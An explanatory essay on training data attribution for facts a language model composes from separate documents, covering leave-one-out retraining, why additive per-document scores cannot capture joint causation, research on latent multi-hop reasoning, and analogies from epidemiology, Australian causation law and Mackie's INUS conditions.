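# Joint causation in training data and why a composed fact has no single source

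## Composed facts and the search for a source

A language model is a program that learns to continue text by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters, as it processes a huge collection of training documents. Training data attribution is the attempt to estimate how particular training documents contributed to a model's output. In the simplest case, the model answers a factual question, and attribution should identify the document from which the model learned the answer. But some answers appear in no document, because a model can combine two statements that it learned from different documents. Both documents then contributed to the answer, although neither contains it.

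In an invented example, document A says that Mira Osk designed the Halden Bridge, and document B says that she was born in Tavik. Nothing else in the training collection mentions Osk. When asked where the designer of the Halden Bridge was born, the model correctly answers "Tavik", but a search of the collection finds no single sentence that says the bridge's designer was born there.

No training document states that the designer of the Halden Bridge was born in Tavik. This is a composed fact, which follows from facts stated in different documents. Each stated fact needed to reach it is a hop, and here there are two, one from the bridge to Osk and one from Osk to Tavik. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used a similar example in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They trained models on separate statements that a fictional Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city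 called Showing, then asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. The models failed unless they wrote out the intermediate step first. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) uses an earlier term, "compositionality gap", for cases in which a model answers both single questions but misses the combined one. The Osk example uses a model that succeeds, because we can only ask what caused an answer if the model gives one.

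Whether a fact is composed depends on the training data as well as on the fact. If one obituary in the training data had called Osk "the Tavik-born designer of the Halden Bridge", a model could have memorised the connection. This is very hard to rule out with real people and places, since someone would have to search all the training data for every possible wording. Balesni and colleagues invented their couples and cities for this reason.

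*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines attribution as measuring the influence of each training entity on a model behaviour. To apply this definition, researchers must choose the behaviour, the entity and the measure of influence. In the example, the behaviour is the answer "Tavik", or the probability that the model gives to it. The entity is a document, although researchers also attribute outputs to single words, groups of documents and whole datasets. The measure is usually one score per entity, whose size shows how strong the influence is and whose sign shows whether the entity pushed the model towards the behaviour or away from it.

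Some people want a source so they can check an answer against the text, and correct the text if the answer is wrong. Others want to remove a document for privacy or copyright reasons, or to pay its owner.

### Retraining without a document

To say that a document "contributed" to an answer, one needs some idea of what would have happened without it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat naming the training examples responsible for a behaviour as a prediction that a model trained without them will no longer show it. To test this for a document A, researchers train a model on the full collection, ask it the question and score its answer. They then train a new model from scratch by the same procedure, but without A, and ask again. The change in the score is the effect of leaving A out. This retraining is the field's reference experiment,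 against which researchers judge methods that need less computation.

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a small experiment of this kind. The experimenters corrupted some of the training data, for example by writing "Canada" instead of "Italy", so that the trained model repeated the false fact. For each entity, they removed the ten training examples that a given method had ranked highest, retrained the model on the rest and asked it the same questions again. The retrained model gave fewer false answers when attribution methods had picked the ten examples than when simpler baseline methods had. However, removing ten examples at once measures their combined effect and doesn't show what effect any one of them had.

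Noise makes it hard to test the effect of a single document. Training starts from random parameter values and uses the documents in a random order, so two models trained on identical data can differ in their answers. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) points out that these differences often hide the effect of removing one example, which is usually tiny. The remedy is to train many times with the example and many times without it, then take the average difference, which is known as expected leave-one-out. Averaging gives the reference experiment a clearer meaning but requires many more training runs.

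The number of training runs needed to test single removals grows quickly, even with a small model. *LoRIF* (2026) tested them on GPT2-small, using only 1,024 short text sequences as training data. It picked 50 of the sequences at random and, for each of 50 random seeds, trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked a different one of the picked sequences. Models with the same seed shared their starting values and data order, so the missing sequence was the only planned difference between them. This took 2,550 training runs and tested fewer than 5 per cent of the sequences.

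Training a large model even once is expensive. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of their model with 32 billion parameters, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors. They put the cost at $2.75 million, at two dollars per processor-hour. *OLMoTrace* (2025) counts 3.2 billion training documents for a model of the same size from the preceding generation. Retraining once for each document, with that document left out, would cost nearly nine quadrillion dollars at the Olmo 3 price, not counting repeat runs to average out the noise. Commercial models can cost far more to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million.

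Someone who already suspects documents A and B can test them with a handful of training runs. Without known suspects, the search takes many more runs, and more still if it has to cover combinations, since 3.2 billion documents form about five billion billion pairs. Researchers therefore either use estimators that avoid retraining or set up cases in which they know the responsible documents beforehand. Yu and colleagues did the latter by training a finished model a little further on fictitious facts, which it could not have learned anywhere else.

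Averaged over many runs, retraining shows what a training procedure tends to produce with and without a document. It doesn't show which traces of the training data one finished model used when it wrote "Tavik", which someone holding that model may want to know. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction and treats retraining as an important target, but does not accept it as the only ground truth. One advantage of the retraining question is that everyone can agree on what would settle it, even when nobody can pay for the runs.

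### The outcome function

A single function, v, can record the results of all possible retrainings. For any set of documents S, v(S) is the score of the model's answer after training on S. The score can be the probability of the right answer, or 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) defines v this way, as a function that assigns a number to every subset of the training data. For the Osk example, we only need to vary A and B. The rest of the collection stays in place, because without those other documents the model would not have learned to read the question. "Nothing" then means neither A nor B, and v has four values.

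| Documents included | v(S) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| A alone | 0 |
| B alone | 0 |
| A and B | 1 |

With A alone, a model can connect the bridge with Osk but lacks her birthplace, while with B alone it has the birthplace but no reason to connect it with the bridge. Only the last row, with both documents, gives "Tavik", so A and B are jointly needed documents.

The zeros and the one are an idealisation. A real model might occasionally produce "Tavik" by chance without training on A, or fail to combine the hops even after training on both documents, so averages over many runs would lie between 0 and 1. Heidari and colleagues use the same simplification in their theory, where the model answers a question correctly exactly when the training data contains every group of documents the question requires. They call this setting stylised. A question with k hops, each in its own group, therefore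 requires all k groups.

The table can also be written as a formula. Let z<sub>A</sub> be 1 if document A is in the training set and 0 if it is not, and define z<sub>B</sub> likewise for document B. Then v = z<sub>A</sub> × z<sub>B</sub>, which is 1 when both documents are in the training set and 0 otherwise.

### Why no list of scores adds up to the table

Suppose an attribution method returns one score for each document, a for document A and b for document B. The natural way to use these scores is to add the score of each document present to a constant c, the score of the answer with neither document. The predicted score of the answer is then c with neither document, c + a with A alone, c + b with B alone and c + a + b with both.

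No choice of numbers makes these predictions match the table. The first row requires c = 0, so the second requires a = 0 and the third requires b = 0. The prediction for both documents is then 0, but the true value is 1. This holds however the scores are obtained, even by a perfect method with unlimited computing power.

Trying out some plausible scores, with the constant at 0, shows where each list goes wrong.

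| Documents included | True v(S) | Scores 0 and 0 | Scores ½ and ½ | Scores 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| B alone | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Scores of ½ give the correct value for A and B together, but they predict half an answer from A alone, which actually gives none. Scores of 1 predict a whole answer from either document and two answers from both. If the constant can also differ from 0, the best compromise is c = −¼ with a score of ½ for each document. Its predictions are off by exactly ¼ in all four cases, including a negative score of −¼ for training without A and B, and no other choice of constant and scores has a smaller largest error.

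The problem arises because a fixed score gives a document the same predicted effect regardless of what else is in the training set. Heidari and colleagues prove this for any list of scores that is computed once and then summed for different training sets. In the Osk example, however, the actual effect of adding A depends entirely on B. Adding A changes the score by 0 if B is absent and by 1 if B is present.

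A score for A can still correctly measure one comparison, such as the full training set against the full set without A, as long as nobody adds it to the score for B and treats the sum as their joint effect. Heidari and colleagues note that a method can also avoid their result by recomputing scores whenever the training set changes. In practice, people do add scores. Deng and colleagues observe that the usual ways of selecting training data by attribution score treat each piece's influence as independent of the others, which fails when one piece is useful only if another is present. A composed fact is about the clearest possible example of this dependence.

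### Facts that one document states, and facts that many repeat

Addition works for a simpler kind of fact. Suppose document C states that the Halden Bridge opened in 1931, and no other document gives the year or any hint of it. When asked for the year, the model answers correctly if C was in its training set and fails if it was not, whether or not A and B were there. A score of 1 for C and 0 for A and B therefore reproduces every value of v. "The source is C" has a definite meaning here, because someone can check the date by opening C and make the model lose it by removing C and retraining.

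Dozens of differently worded articles may each state a well-known fact, such as Yu and colleagues' example that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. Their benchmark varies the number of documents behind each fact from 1 to 50. If there are just two such articles, and either is enough for the model to learn the fact, v is 0 for neither article and 1 for the first, for the second and for both. One score per document fails here too, because two scores of 1 add up to 2. This sum is too high because either article can replace the other, whereas the sum for A and B is too low because they achieve nothing apart. A reader can check Curie's birthplace in any one of the articles, but checking the answer "Tavik" requires opening both A and B and drawing the conclusion that neither states.

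## When language models combine facts from separate documents

The Osk example assumes that a model trained on documents A and B will answer "Tavik". Real models often don't, even when they recall both hops easily. Their success depends on how they learned the hops and whether they write out the intermediate step. It also depends on other training data, which may mention neither Osk nor Tavik.

### Two invented facts

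The experiment by Balesni and colleagues on invented couples closely resembles the Osk example. Each of the 693 couples had two hops, a marriage and the birthplace of one spouse. The experimenters fine-tuned (trained a little further) four finished models from 2024 on these facts: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. A couple's two hops always appeared in separate documents, and each hop appeared in 30 different wordings.

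For 450 of the couples, the training data also contained the combined question about the spouse's birthplace, answered both directly and step by step. These examples gave the models a chance to learn to combine hops. For the other 243 couples, the training data contained only the single hops, and the experimenters kept the combined questions for the test.

All four models recalled the single hops well, but their direct answers to the combined questions were no better than chance. A model might still have learned something without getting any answers right, for instance by making the correct city slightly more probable. The experimenters checked this in Llama and Qwen by comparing the loss, which is higher for text the model rates as less probable, on the correct answers and on randomly shuffled ones, and found almost no difference. In this experiment, then, v stays at chance level even with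 both documents in the training set, so there is no joint effect to attribute.

One suspected cause was the order in which a model looks up facts. These models process text through a fixed stack of layers, so they have to find the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. If facts ended up in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy should be near 50 per cent. Balesni and colleagues nevertheless forced the right order by training the lower layers on the marriages and the upper layers on the birthplaces. Llama still failed, and it also failed after extra training that rewarded it for representing the spouse internally while processing the combined question.

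Llama did answer some of the combined questions directly when both hops were in the same training document. Its accuracy stayed about the same when a few personal details about the couple separated the two hops, fell when facts about three other couples separated them, and dropped to chance with facts about ten. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a shared document lets the model link the first person directly to the city, without going through the spouse. If so, the answer depends on one document that contains both hops, not on joint causation between documents.

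Llama also had some success when the prompt contained both of the facts it had to combine, among facts about ten other couples. No training document supplied the facts in that test, although the model must have learned how to combine them during training.

Their last experiment paired an invented fact with a real one. They fine-tuned Llama on 17 small sets of facts about fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that also required a real fact, such as who created her favourite language. Llama recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20 per cent of the combined questions directly. It couldn't have memorised those answers, because nobody had written about these people before.

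This is strong evidence that a model can combine facts from separate documents without writing out the intermediate step. The answer about Scala's creator needs the fine-tuning text about Hassan-Virtanen, which has no substitute. It also needs a pretraining document that names the creator, but there are probably many, and any of them might be enough. Balesni and colleagues found the success surprising and could not explain why one real hop made such a difference.

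### Real facts in large models

Earlier, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of silent composition inside the model. They used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and tested whether the prompt strengthened the model's internal recall of Stevie Wonder, and whether stronger recall then helped the model use what it knew about his mother. On average, they found substantial evidence for the first step but only moderate evidence for the second. Larger models did better only on the first step.

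Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 models from 2023 to 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two-hop questions about real people, works and places. They counted only questions for which a model answered both single hops correctly. Many models scored zero in most question categories when they answered directly, although the gap between direct and step-by-step answers seemed to shrink in larger models.

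More recent open models do better. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) switched off the reasoning mode of recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models and asked them questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. They too kept only questions where a model knew every hop. From memory, the models correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of the two-hop questions, but at most 12 per cent of those with four or more hops. When the prompt supplied the hops, under invented names and mixed with sixteen decoy chains, the models answered every two-hop question correctly.

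The 37 to 64 per cent figure is best read as an upper estimate of how often these models combine facts from separate documents. A biography of Steven Spielberg is likely to mention both *Jaws* and 1946, so a model may have linked the film to the year without going through the director. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata, a public database of facts, directly links entities that are not neighbours in the chain, but a single document could still mention both ends. According to Balesni and colleagues, earlier research suggests that memorised answers explain much, but not all, of the models' success on real-world questions.

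A stricter test would use only questions whose subject and answer never occur together in any pretraining document. Outsiders can't run this test on a model whose developer keeps the pretraining data secret. Even a clean test would leave some doubt about answers to other questions, since the same model can both combine separate facts and use a shortcut from subject to answer. Balesni and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found internal mechanisms for both real two-hop reasoning and shortcuts. An answer that draws on both would depend partly on the two separate facts and partly on a document that contains both the subject and the answer.

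How many reasoning steps a model can take without writing them out is a separate question from where it learned the facts. *Think Fast* (2026), whose tests include GPT-5.4, reports that state-of-the-art models can reliably follow five or six hops this way. In *ImplicitHop*, however, the same model could follow a chain of facts given in the prompt but fail on an equally long chain from memory. A high score on a multi-hop benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an answer came from several training documents. These benchmarks also do not measure how often the questions people ordinarily ask have composed answers.

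### Data that teaches a model to combine facts

With small models, researchers can control every training example. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer model from scratch on a miniature world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 relations to other entities, which gave 40,000 stated facts. The training data also contained 273,600 composed facts, each written without naming the intermediate entity, as in "the birthplace of the designer of the bridge is Tavik". Wang and colleagues introduced this way of building the data in 2024, and *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) also uses it.

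The experimenters kept 2,000 of the stated facts out of all the composed examples, so the model saw these "unpractised" facts only on their own. It also trained on combinations that used the other 38,000, the "practised" facts. In the test, the model had to answer questions about combinations it had never seen.

The model first memorised the composed examples. After much longer training, it began to answer new combinations of practised facts, and eventually got all of them right. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking. Later still, the model improved on questions with an unpractised first hop, but it never learned to answer those with an unpractised second hop.

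| First hop | Second hop | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | all correct | 100% |
| unpractised | practised | improves late in training | 97% |
| practised | unpractised | near chance | 97% |
| unpractised | unpractised | near chance | 84% |

In the paper's explanation, the lower layers identify the intermediate entity in a two-hop question, and the upper layers must use it to look up the second fact. But when the model trains on a single fact, the lower layers already find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. The upper layers therefore learn to look up a fact only if it is the second hop in some composed example. The looped model in the last column avoids this problem by running its input through the same layers twice, so a fact available on the first pass is also available on the second.

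The models in the two columns can both learn from the same stated facts and composed examples, but only the looped one reliably answers questions with an unpractised second hop. For attribution, this means that a document's contribution depends on the model's architecture as well as on the other documents. The result also holds for natural language, though less completely. On sentences drawn from Wikidata, a looped GPT-style model answered 79 per cent of the questions in which only the second hop was unpractised, and 66 per cent of those in which both hops were.

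The asymmetry may also explain the puzzle about Scala. For the invented couples in the test, both hops were unpractised, and the models failed. Hassan-Virtanen was also new, but pretraining had probably included many texts that combined facts about Scala with other facts, which would make the second hop practised. This explanation remains a conjecture because Balesni and colleagues did not test it, and Llama's training differs greatly from that of a small model on symbols.

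In the miniature world, the composed examples are enabling data for new questions, which means they teach the model to combine the hops without stating any of them. The model trains on 7.2 composed facts for each practised fact (273,600 divided by 38,000). Balesni and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Wang and colleagues as evidence that this ratio is crucial to whether a model learns to combine hops or just memorises composed answers. Their own training data had only one composed fact for every two stated facts, even among the 450 demonstrated couples. They say this may explain the failure, and that nobody knows whether ordinary pretraining data has a high enough ratio.

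The composed examples can also make a stated hop less important. On average, each practised fact is the second hop in about seven composed examples. Suppose the training data says that Osk designed an old mill, and that the mill's designer was born in Tavik. A model could learn something about Osk's birthplace from these even without document B. So in the miniature world, a correct answer shows that the model had enough data to combine the hops, but not that it needed the particular document stating either one.

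Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found a narrower benefit from enabling data in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They wrote biographies of 100,000 fictional people, gave each person a friend and an enemy, and trained small GPT-2 models on the text. For one group of people, the pretraining data also included composed statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend. For a second group, it included only the biographies. With the best mixture of formats, the model correctly answered 76 per cent of two-hop questions about people in the first group who were left out of the later question-and-answer training. For the second group, it correctly answered 1 per cent, although it recalled 82 per cent of their single facts.

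The wording of the composed statements made a large difference. When they always named the friend, the model later answered only 2 per cent of the questions that left the name out. Statements in ordinary language that omitted the friend's name raised this to 54 per cent. Part of this success may be recall, because the pretraining data also contained composed statements about the tested people. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the model learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable method.

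They conclude that a model must see a person in composed statements before it can silently combine facts about that person. This fits their small models, but Llama answered some questions about people who had never appeared in any composed text. The looped models also contradict the conclusion, because they combined facts that no composed example had used. Perhaps standard models need such practice mainly for the second hop.

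Even the format of stated facts can affect whether a model can use them. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) presented single facts in the position where a model would meet them as second hops, but this alone did not let the model use unpractised facts. The model succeeded when practised and unpractised facts also shared a representation aligned to that position, which connected the new facts to the rule it had already learned. An answer can therefore depend on how unrelated facts appear in the training data.

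Models may need enabling data even to combine facts in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens (word-sized pieces of text). The test prompt gave three people's birth years, then said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, which required combining two statements, no model reliably beat the one-in-three chance of guessing right. The largest standard models were right about 50 per cent of the time with a short prompt, but lost most of this advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

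These were base models, which had not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models got every two-hop question right when the prompt supplied the facts, but they differ from the base models in scale and training, and they took a different test, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of reasoning over a prompt early in pretraining, because a missing skill can be hard to add later.

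Documents in ordinary pretraining data aren't labeled as enabling. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) searched for such documents using influence functions, which estimate from gradients and curvature how an output would change if a training document's weight changed slightly. The study applied this method to two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens, and compared factual questions with simple mathematical problems.

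For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions relied on mostly different documents. For the mathematical problems, they rarely contained the answer or the intermediate results. The same documents tended to matter for many problems of one type, and they often demonstrated a method through formulas or code. This suggests that documents can help a model reason without supplying the facts it reasons about. However, the evidence consists of estimates from arithmetic and algebra problems, so it doesn't show that silent two-hop recall works the same way.

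### Writing out the intermediate step

A model can avoid silent composition by writing out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In the Osk example, it might first write that Mira Osk designed the Halden Bridge and then that Osk was born in Tavik. The first sentence requires only the fact in document A. Once the name "Osk" is in the text, the second requires only the fact in document B. The model therefore recalls the two facts separately, and each may have its own source.

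The probability of writing both steps correctly is the probability of "Osk" given the question, multiplied by the probability of "Tavik" given the question and "Osk". In the idealised example, these probabilities are again 0 or 1.

| Documents included | Writes "Osk" | Writes "Tavik" when given "Osk" | Completes both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
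| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the same as before, so the complete answer still needs both documents. But the intermediate name is now visible, so an experimenter can supply it and score the second step separately, which isn't possible when the model combines the facts silently. A score of 1 for A and 0 for B matches the first step exactly, and the reverse scores match the second.

The models could answer the questions about invented couples when they wrote out the steps. Each fact they recalled still had many possible sources, though, because the training data stated it in 30 wordings. Removing one wording would probably have changed little.

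Llama needed training data beyond the facts themselves to combine them step by step. When Balesni and colleagues left out the examples of step-by-step answers, it became much worse at combining facts in writing, even though it recalled the individual facts as well as before. The omitted examples were about other couples and contained neither of the facts needed for any test question.

A model may write a reasoning step without using it, and Balesni and colleagues cite several studies in which the written reasoning did not reliably reflect what caused the answer. To test this in the Osk example, an experimenter could replace "Osk" in the model's reasoning with the name of another designer whose birthplace the model knows. If the model then gives that person's birthplace, the second step depends on the written name. If it still answers "Tavik", it may have memorised the link between the bridge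 and the city, in which case attributing the answer to two separate recalls would misidentify its sources.

### Inference from many weak clues

A composed fact can also depend on many documents, none of which is necessary on its own. For example, in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on distances between known cities and one city that the documents never named. The model could then identify the unknown city as Paris without seeing any of the distances in the prompt or writing out its reasoning. Other models, trained only on the results of individual coin flips, could identify whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

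Geometry shows how the city differs from the Osk example. On a flat map, one exact distance from a known city places the unknown city somewhere on a circle. A second distance, from another known city, leaves at most two possible points, and a third identifies the right one if the three known cities do not lie on a line. Someone with exactly three distances needs them all, but someone with forty can lose any one and still locate the city, because many different groups of three are enough. A language model can likewise draw on many overlapping clues, though it doesn't necessarily do this calculation.

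Each coin toss is an even weaker clue. Suppose the coin is either fair or lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and both are equally likely at first. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin is biased by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. After 70 heads and 30 tails, the odds are about 3,700 to 1. Removing one head lowers them to about 2,700 to 1, which still strongly favours the biased coin.

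If each flip is in its own document, none of the hundred documents states that the coin is biased, and none is necessary for the conclusion. Removing all of them would leave the model with no evidence about the coin. Documents A and B, by contrast, each supply a different hop, and more copies of one cannot replace the other.

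## The but-for test with two needed documents

Lawyers often decide whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. This is called the but-for test. By the same test, a training document counts as a cause of an answer if the model would not have produced the answer without it. Researchers can run the test by removing the document and retraining the model.

In the Osk example, removing either document lowers v from 1 to 0, so both pass the but-for test. If a document's credit is the share of the score lost by removing it, A and B each get 100 per cent, for a total of 200 per cent for one answer.

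### Why the credits can exceed 100 per cent

The total looks wrong if we think of credit as shares of a single whole. Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same puzzle. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) discusses phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that can lead to intellectual disability. A suitable diet prevents the disability, though many people consider the disorder purely genetic. The disability therefore requires both the genes and an ordinary diet. Changing either would have prevented the harm, so all such cases are due to genes and all are also due to diet.

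The 100 per cent for A and the 100 per cent for B are consistent because they describe different changes. Each is how much of the answer is lost when that document is removed and the other is kept. As before, their sum is not the effect of removing both.

The overlap can also be partial, and usually would be in a real model whose scores lie between 0 and 1. Rothman and Greenland give invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for people who only drink, 4 for people who only smoke and 12 for people who do both. If the people who did both had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases among them, or 75 per cent. By the same reasoning, alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67 per cent. The two figures add to 142 per cent because some cases needed both smoking and alcohol.

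Scientists have wrongly expected such figures to add up to 100 per cent. In the 1970s, an unpublished paper from the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposure at work accounted for as much as 40 per cent of cancer. Some critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that far less than 40 per cent was left. Rothman and Greenland point out that this objection assumes every case has just one cause. The total has no upper limit. *The causal pie model* applies the same idea to evolutionary biology, and counts "500% causality" for a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source. A question with five hops, each in one document, would also give 500 per cent.

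We also can't find the "true" shares by looking at which document makes more difference in practice, because that depends on which document varies between training sets. Rothman and Greenland use the example of yellow shanks, a trait that certain fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain but feeds some birds white corn, concludes that it comes from the diet. Similarly, a developer whose training sets always contain B but only sometimes contain A would find that A decides whether the model answers "Tavik", while one who always includes A but only sometimes B would find that B does. Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and diet. People who have to divide a payment between A and B need an additional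 rule, such as the Shapley or Banzhaf value.

### Asking whether a document is enough alone

The opposite test is whether a document is enough for the answer on its own. A alone gives v = 0, and so does B alone, so both fail. Their credits therefore total 0 per cent, whereas the but-for test gives a total of 200 per cent from the same four values of v. Document C, which states the year when the bridge opened, passes both tests because the model needs C to answer and C is enough.

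As before, "alone" means without the other documents under comparison but with the rest of the collection still in place. The University of Idaho's *INUS Analysis of Causation* explains that the philosopher J. L. Mackie used the term "causal field" for the background against which people look for a cause. If the comparison includes more of the collection, such as enabling data, more documents will pass the but-for test and fewer will be enough alone.

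### Three copies of A and two of B

Suppose that three documents, A1, A2 and A3, each state that Osk designed the bridge, and that B1 and B2 each state that she was born in Tavik. Their wording may differ, but any one of them is enough for the model to learn its hop. They are redundant documents, or copies for short.

Without A1, the model can still learn the first hop from A2 or A3, so v stays at 1. The same holds for each of the other four documents, so all five fail the but-for test. The total credit has fallen from 200 per cent to 0, even though the training data now supports the answer better. None of the five is enough alone either. Yet the model gives the answer because of them, since it would lose the answer if all five were removed.

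Medical studies have the same problem. In *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, Gatto and Campbell (2010) consider people who acquire two complete sets of conditions for a disease, either of which would have made them ill. Comparing disease rates then underestimates the effect of an exposure and can make a true cause look harmless, even in an unbiased study.

A formula gives v for any number of hops and copies. With z defined as before, the formula for the five documents is

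v(S) = [1 − (1 − z<sub>A1</sub>)(1 − z<sub>A2</sub>)(1 − z<sub>A3</sub>)] × [1 − (1 − z<sub>B1</sub>)(1 − z<sub>B2</sub>)].

Each factor (1 − z) is 1 if its document is missing. The product of the three factors for A is therefore 1 only if all three copies are missing, and subtracting it from 1 gives a bracket that equals 1 if at least one copy is present. The second bracket does the same for B. Multiplying the brackets gives 1 exactly when the training set covers both hops. In general,

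v(S) = ∏<sub>hops</sub> [1 − ∏<sub>documents of that hop</sub> (1 − z)],

where ∏ means that we multiply the terms together. Heidari and colleagues use this formula for questions that require one item from each of several sets of alternatives. With one document per hop, it reduces to the earlier z<sub>A</sub> × z<sub>B</sub>. With one hop and several documents, it describes a widely repeated fact such as Marie Curie's birthplace.

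The formula assumes that a copy either teaches its hop completely or is absent, which is too simple for real training. Heidari and colleagues tested how well fixed scores work in practice, using an arithmetic task with 24 groups of training data. Some groups taught the same relation and others taught different ones. They trained a separate network on each of many subsets, then tried to predict the results for unseen subsets. After 1,024 training runs, adding fixed scores gave a normalised squared error of 0.67, against 0.07 for the best model that could represent products like those in the formula. This supports the general shape of the formula, though not its exact zeros and ones.

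The five documents can form 32 training sets, of which 21 produce the answer. Two short lists contain the same information as a full list of these sets.

| Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal removal sets |
|---|---|
| {A1, B1}, {A1, B2} | {A1, A2, A3} |
| {A2, B1}, {A2, B2} | {B1, B2} |
| {A3, B1}, {A3, B2} | |

A set of documents is sufficient if it is enough to produce the answer, and minimal if no member can be dropped. Here each minimal sufficient set contains one copy of A and one copy of B, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. A removal set is a set of documents whose removal destroys the answer, and it is minimal if no member can be left in place. Destroying the answer requires breaking all six pairs, so there are two minimal removal sets, one with every copy of A and one with every copy of B.

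Adding copies of the documents increases the number of minimal sufficient sets but not the number of minimal removal sets. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment on invented couples, each hop appeared in 30 wordings. If any one wording of each hop had been enough, each composed fact would have had 900 minimal sufficient sets but only two minimal removal sets, each containing all 30 wordings of one hop.

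### How a court limited the test

Courts cannot treat a harm as having no cause just because it had several causes. In *March v Stramare*, the High Court of Australia considered the limits of the but-for test. An employee of a fruit and vegetable business had parked a truck at night along the centre line of a six-lane road in Adelaide, with its hazard lights on. March, who was drunk and speeding, drove into it and sued. The trial judge assigned 30 per cent of the responsibility to the truck's driver and his employer, and 70 per cent to March. An appeal court then blamed the crash on March's drunkenness alone. In 1991 the High Court restored the trial judge's decision.

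The crash resembles the case of A and B because it took both a badly parked truck and a drunk driver, so each passes the but-for test. Four of the five judges still held that the test is useful but not the only test of causation, and that deciding causation also calls for common sense and value judgements. Two of them pointed to harms with several causes. Justice Deane argued that if there are two independent causes and each is enough, the test leads to the absurd conclusion that neither caused the harm. He also objected that the test counts too many things as causes, since having a head is necessary for decapitation but does not cause it. Documents that taught the model to read English are necessary for the answer "Tavik" in a similar way.

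Both sides passed the but-for test in full, and the 30 and 70 per cent came from a separate judgement about how to apportion liability. According to the Australian legal journal Hearsay, the High Court later said in another case, *Medlin*, that two causes can each satisfy the law's test when the damage required both. The New South Wales Court of Appeal dealt with redundancy in a 2012 asbestos case, holding each defendant liable where the contributions of two or more had been sufficient to cause the damage, according to Mondaq's *Each period of exposure to asbestos held to have made a contribution* (2012).

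Justice McHugh, the fifth judge in *March*, wanted to keep the but-for test as the only test of causation. He thought appeals to common sense would make decisions less consistent, and that courts should treat any further limits on liability openly as policy. The law has since moved partly toward his view. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers, in *March v Stramare*, note that Australia's Civil Liability Acts have revived the but-for test, and a judge's speech on the Federal Court's website, *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, suggests the common-sense approach may be in decline. Common sense would be even harder to apply to training data, because few people have intuitions about which of three similar web pages a model learned something from.

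### Causes as members of a sufficient set

Philosophers and legal scholars have looked for a more exact repair to the but-for test. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) proposed that a cause is often an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. He rejected the idea that a cause must be both necessary and sufficient. Document A1 fits the INUS definition. It is insufficient alone, but the pair {A1, B1} is sufficient and would not be without A1. The pair is unnecessary because any of five other pairs would also produce the answer. The same reasoning applies to the other four documents, so all five are INUS conditions for the answer.

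However, Mackie did not think that an INUS condition could always be called a cause. According to the University of Idaho notes, a person who says that one thing caused another often also implies that no sufficient set without the supposed cause was present on that occasion. The pair {A2, B1} was present and does not include A1. On this fuller reading, A1 did not cause the answer, which is the same result the but-for test gave.

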